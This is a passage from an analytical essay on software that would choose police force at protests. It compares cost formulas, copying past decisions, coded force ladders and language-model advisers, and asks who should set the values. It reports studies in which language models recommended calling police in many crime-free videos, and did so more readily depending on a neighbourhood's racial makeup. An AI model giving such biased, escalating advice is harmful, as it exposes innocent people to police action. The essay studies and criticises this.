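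The list of milder actions may be incomplete. If the programmer included a warning, an arrest team and a line of officers but forgot about phoning the organisers, the software could exhaust its list before anyone had phoned them. The order is also debatable, since a baton charge at six people may or may not be milder than gas over several hundred.

The estimates of d come from a theory of how crowds behave. In Epstein's simulation, talking cannot change anybody's mind, so d(talking) is as high as d(doing nothing). Software trained in that simulation would learn that dialogue never works, so using gas would almost always qualify as a last resort.

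Someone also has to define the danger. Many milder actions might remove the danger of injury to a bystander, but if the danger is a road still blocked at five o'clock, any action that lets the march continue will fail by definition.

Small estimation errors matter near the limit. If ε is 10% and the software estimates a 12% risk after talking, it is allowed to use gas. But if the estimate could be off by five percentage points, the true risk might be 7%, and gas would be forbidden. The designer could require the whole error range to be above the limit, but then the software might do nothing in an unfamiliar emergency, where its estimates are least certain.

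Police can also create the necessity themselves. Suppose they close a side street, which pushes the crowd up against a line of officers. The danger is now high under every action on the list, unless the list includes reopening the street.

A rule could require the police to try each milder action instead of relying on the software to predict its result. Four attempts of five minutes each would take 20 minutes, which is reasonable when people are throwing plastic bottles but too long when they are about to attack someone. The rule would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and the software would again have to make predictions to recognise them. The constraint is safer as a check on a human commander, because passing it would not by itself release gas.

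### Copying past police decisions

A developer could also avoid writing a cost formula. The alternatives inherit their values from elsewhere.

| Method | Where the weights come from | Theory of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Copy past decisions | The habits of the police who made them | Whatever those officers believed |
| Code a ladder of force | The people who wrote the ladder | One resisting person at a time |
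| Ask a language model | Its training text, its supplier's adjustments and the wording of the question | Unstated, and liable to change with the next version |

To copy police decisions, a developer collects records of past scenes and what officers did, then trains software to predict the decision from the scene. This method is appealing because experienced officers know things they could never write down as a formula.

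Software that copies past police decisions can exaggerate police habits. Suppose police used gas in 70 of 100 similar scenes. Software that always picks the most likely decision would use gas in all 100. It would ignore the judgement of the 30 commanders who held back, who may have noticed something missing from the records.

Police records also leave out some of the best policing. Much of what worked in Lisbon in 2004 was conversation, and officers rarely record a conversation that ends without incident, whereas a baton charge leaves reports, arrests and injuries. The developer could keep only the decisions that turned out well, but would then have to define "well", which brings back a, b and c.

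A more ambitious technique, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from decisions to the weights that would explain them. Suppose it is applied to a commander who used gas in the worked example. If the troublemakers were a fixed group and a and b were both 1, the commander must have set c below 0.002. If force turned others hostile, gas was worse on all three counts, and no sensible weights could explain the choice. The commander might then have cared a great deal about the peaceful marchers but been wrong about how crowds behave. The record of the decision is the same in both cases, so software could learn weights that reflect contempt for protesters from an officer who only made a mistake.

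### A ladder of force as code

Many police forces train officers with a use-of-force ladder, which matches the level of force to a person's resistance. The first ladders appeared in the 1980s and early 1990s, and there is no standard version. One common type has six levels: an officer's presence, spoken commands, holds that rarely injure, strikes or pepper spray, weapons such as batons and beanbag rounds, and lethal force. It sorts people into those who comply, those who passively refuse, those who actively resist and those who attack. Generally, only attackers face the top three levels.

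This ladder is easy to program, and a lawyer could check every line of the code, which isn't possible with a large neural network. But the ladder describes an officer facing one person, and a crowd has no single level of resistance. If the software uses the highest level it detects, 20 attackers expose all 1,000 people to weapons, and if it uses the average, they barely change the result. Applying the ladder to each person separately works better. It permits pepper spray against the 20 attackers but not against the other 980 people, so the software may not use gas that would reach everyone.

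The ladder also specifies how much resistance permits a given level of force, but not whether force is needed. It permits a hold on someone who sits in the road and refuses to move, even if the traffic could go another way. The ladder does not include stepping back or calling an organiser.

If people respond to force with force, a use-of-force ladder can cause escalation. Suppose police always go one level above the crowd, and the crowd then matches them. If the crowd starts at level one, police reach level six in the fifth round. If police only match the crowd, nothing escalates. Real crowds are less predictable, but a programmer who treats resistance as independent of what the police do would not think to check for this loop.

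These systems depend on sorting people correctly. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines a police drone that sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her. The two are playing airsoft, a game with toy guns. The example shows that a rule can work exactly as written and still hurt an innocent person. It doesn't show that people are better, since human officers have made similar mistakes with fatal results, as Colledanchise points out.

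Ground robots raise another difficulty because people may be afraid of them. In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) argue that American law can justify damaging a robot if someone reasonably believes it is about to hurt them, even if they are mistaken. The robot is property and has no right to defend itself. A coded ladder would probably classify a frightened marcher who kicked a police robot as an attacker and move up a level. Zhu and colleagues discuss robots in public places generally, but a court might take a different view of a robot carrying out a police order.

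### Asking a language model

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can process pictures of a scene and recommend an action in ordinary words, without anyone having to program a ladder or a formula. The experiments so far concern everyday policing, not protests.

In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude frames from 928 home security videos. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether to call the police. Human annotators had seen a crime in 39% of the videos. Gemini never identified one, but it recommended calling the police in 46% of its answers.

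In the videos without a crime, Claude recommended calling the police 43% of the time, Gemini 38.5% and GPT-4 12%, not counting the many questions that GPT-4 refused to answer. GPT-4 and Claude gave different kinds of answer for 77% of the videos. Although the question did not mention the neighbourhood, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after the researchers allowed for the activity, the time of day and other factors. Jain and colleagues had expected any bias to depend on the person's skin colour, but skin colour did not make a recommendation more likely.

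A police force could therefore change its policing by changing its supplier. The wording of the question probably matters too. The researchers' question described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which already suggests a prowler. A question about "rioters near a ministry" could have a similar effect.

These versions are several generations old, and current ones may well be more consistent. But even a perfectly consistent adviser could apply a policing model that nobody chose.

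Police forces might therefore test language models against their own rules. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 75 questions written from South Korean police manuals. Police experts and other language models helped judge the answers. The manuals' answers scored 3.88 out of 5 overall, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini scored between 2.69 and 3.06. The models did worst on emergency calls, traffic and security. They answered without seeing the manuals, so a system that could look things up would probably do better.

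The test grades answers against the manual. Lee and colleagues intend police in other countries to substitute answers that fit their own laws, which makes the test easy to reuse. But if a force's manual prescribed escalated force, software that suggested phoning the organisers would lose marks. A high score would show that the software had learned the manual's policing model, whatever that model was.

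*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) uses a design that could expose hidden weights. It gives eleven language models pairs of emergency call transcripts that differ in one detail, such as a cue about the caller's or suspect's race or religion, and compares how urgently they classify the calls. For protests, a tester could describe the bottle scene twice and change only the slogan on the banners. If the software recommended talking to pensioners but using gas on students, it would be applying different values of c to different causes. The test would not detect software that recommended gas in both cases, because the two answers would match.

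### Who should set the weights

Most of the people who might choose the weights have an interest in the result. An engineer may choose numbers that make a demonstration look good. A police chief has to answer for broken windows, but seldom for people who gave up protesting and went home. A government may be the target of the march. The people most likely to breathe the gas usually have no say. Zhu and colleagues cite complaints that American police used ground robots in communities that had no part in developing the robots, and that police did not always answer requests for information.

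A legislature is probably the least bad choice for setting the weights. It can debate them in public before any march and apply the same ones to every cause. A majority could still vote for a low c because it dislikes whoever is protesting that year, so courts would have to enforce a minimum. Publishing the weights also carries a risk, because a provocateur could work out how many thrown bottles would trigger gas. Any published rule on force carries that risk, and if police keep a human in charge, that person can decide not to respond to the provocation.

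People would not have to agree on exact values. In the worked example with a fixed crowd, one person could set c 20 times higher than another (0.2 rather than 0.01) and both would still hold back, because gas carries a penalty of 216 under the first person's weights and 30 under the second's. Only values below 0.002 change the decision. A legislature could ask designers to publish these tipping points, and spend its time on the scenes where reasonable people choose values on different sides of a tipping point.

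van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the premise that no set of values will satisfy everyone. They write about robots that keep learning after their release, not about police weapons. Whoever picks the values may not represent all views, the values may conflict or change, and engineers may fail to capture them in software. Because some harmful mistakes will therefore remain, they ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. Their answer is that it must be limited, justified to the public and open to reassessment.

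The first condition rules out many uses of weapons at protests, because Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable. A foam round that occasionally blinds someone would be hard to justify under that standard, while a loudspeaker drone could easily meet it.

Justification is harder still, and depends partly on who bears the risk and who has the power to accept it. Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to a playground, where children will sometimes fall however careful the designer is. But parents can take a child to another playground, while a protester can avoid a police weapon only by giving up the protest. The police, who accept the risk on the protester's behalf, also benefit from the weapon. The proposal doesn't give a numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk or say who would judge it, so one could object that whoever defines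 the term can do so to suit themselves.

Their plan for introducing robots in stages also needs changing. After work on the robot and the setting where people will use it, they would test its learned behavior in public places before allowing it into private ones. A crowded public square is the most dangerous place to start testing a police weapon. A safer first stage would run the software during real marches, unconnected to any weapon, and record what it would have done. Reviewers could then look for marches where it recommended gas but officers tried to talk the crowd down instead. They would learn whether holding back had worked, but could only guess what the gas would have done.
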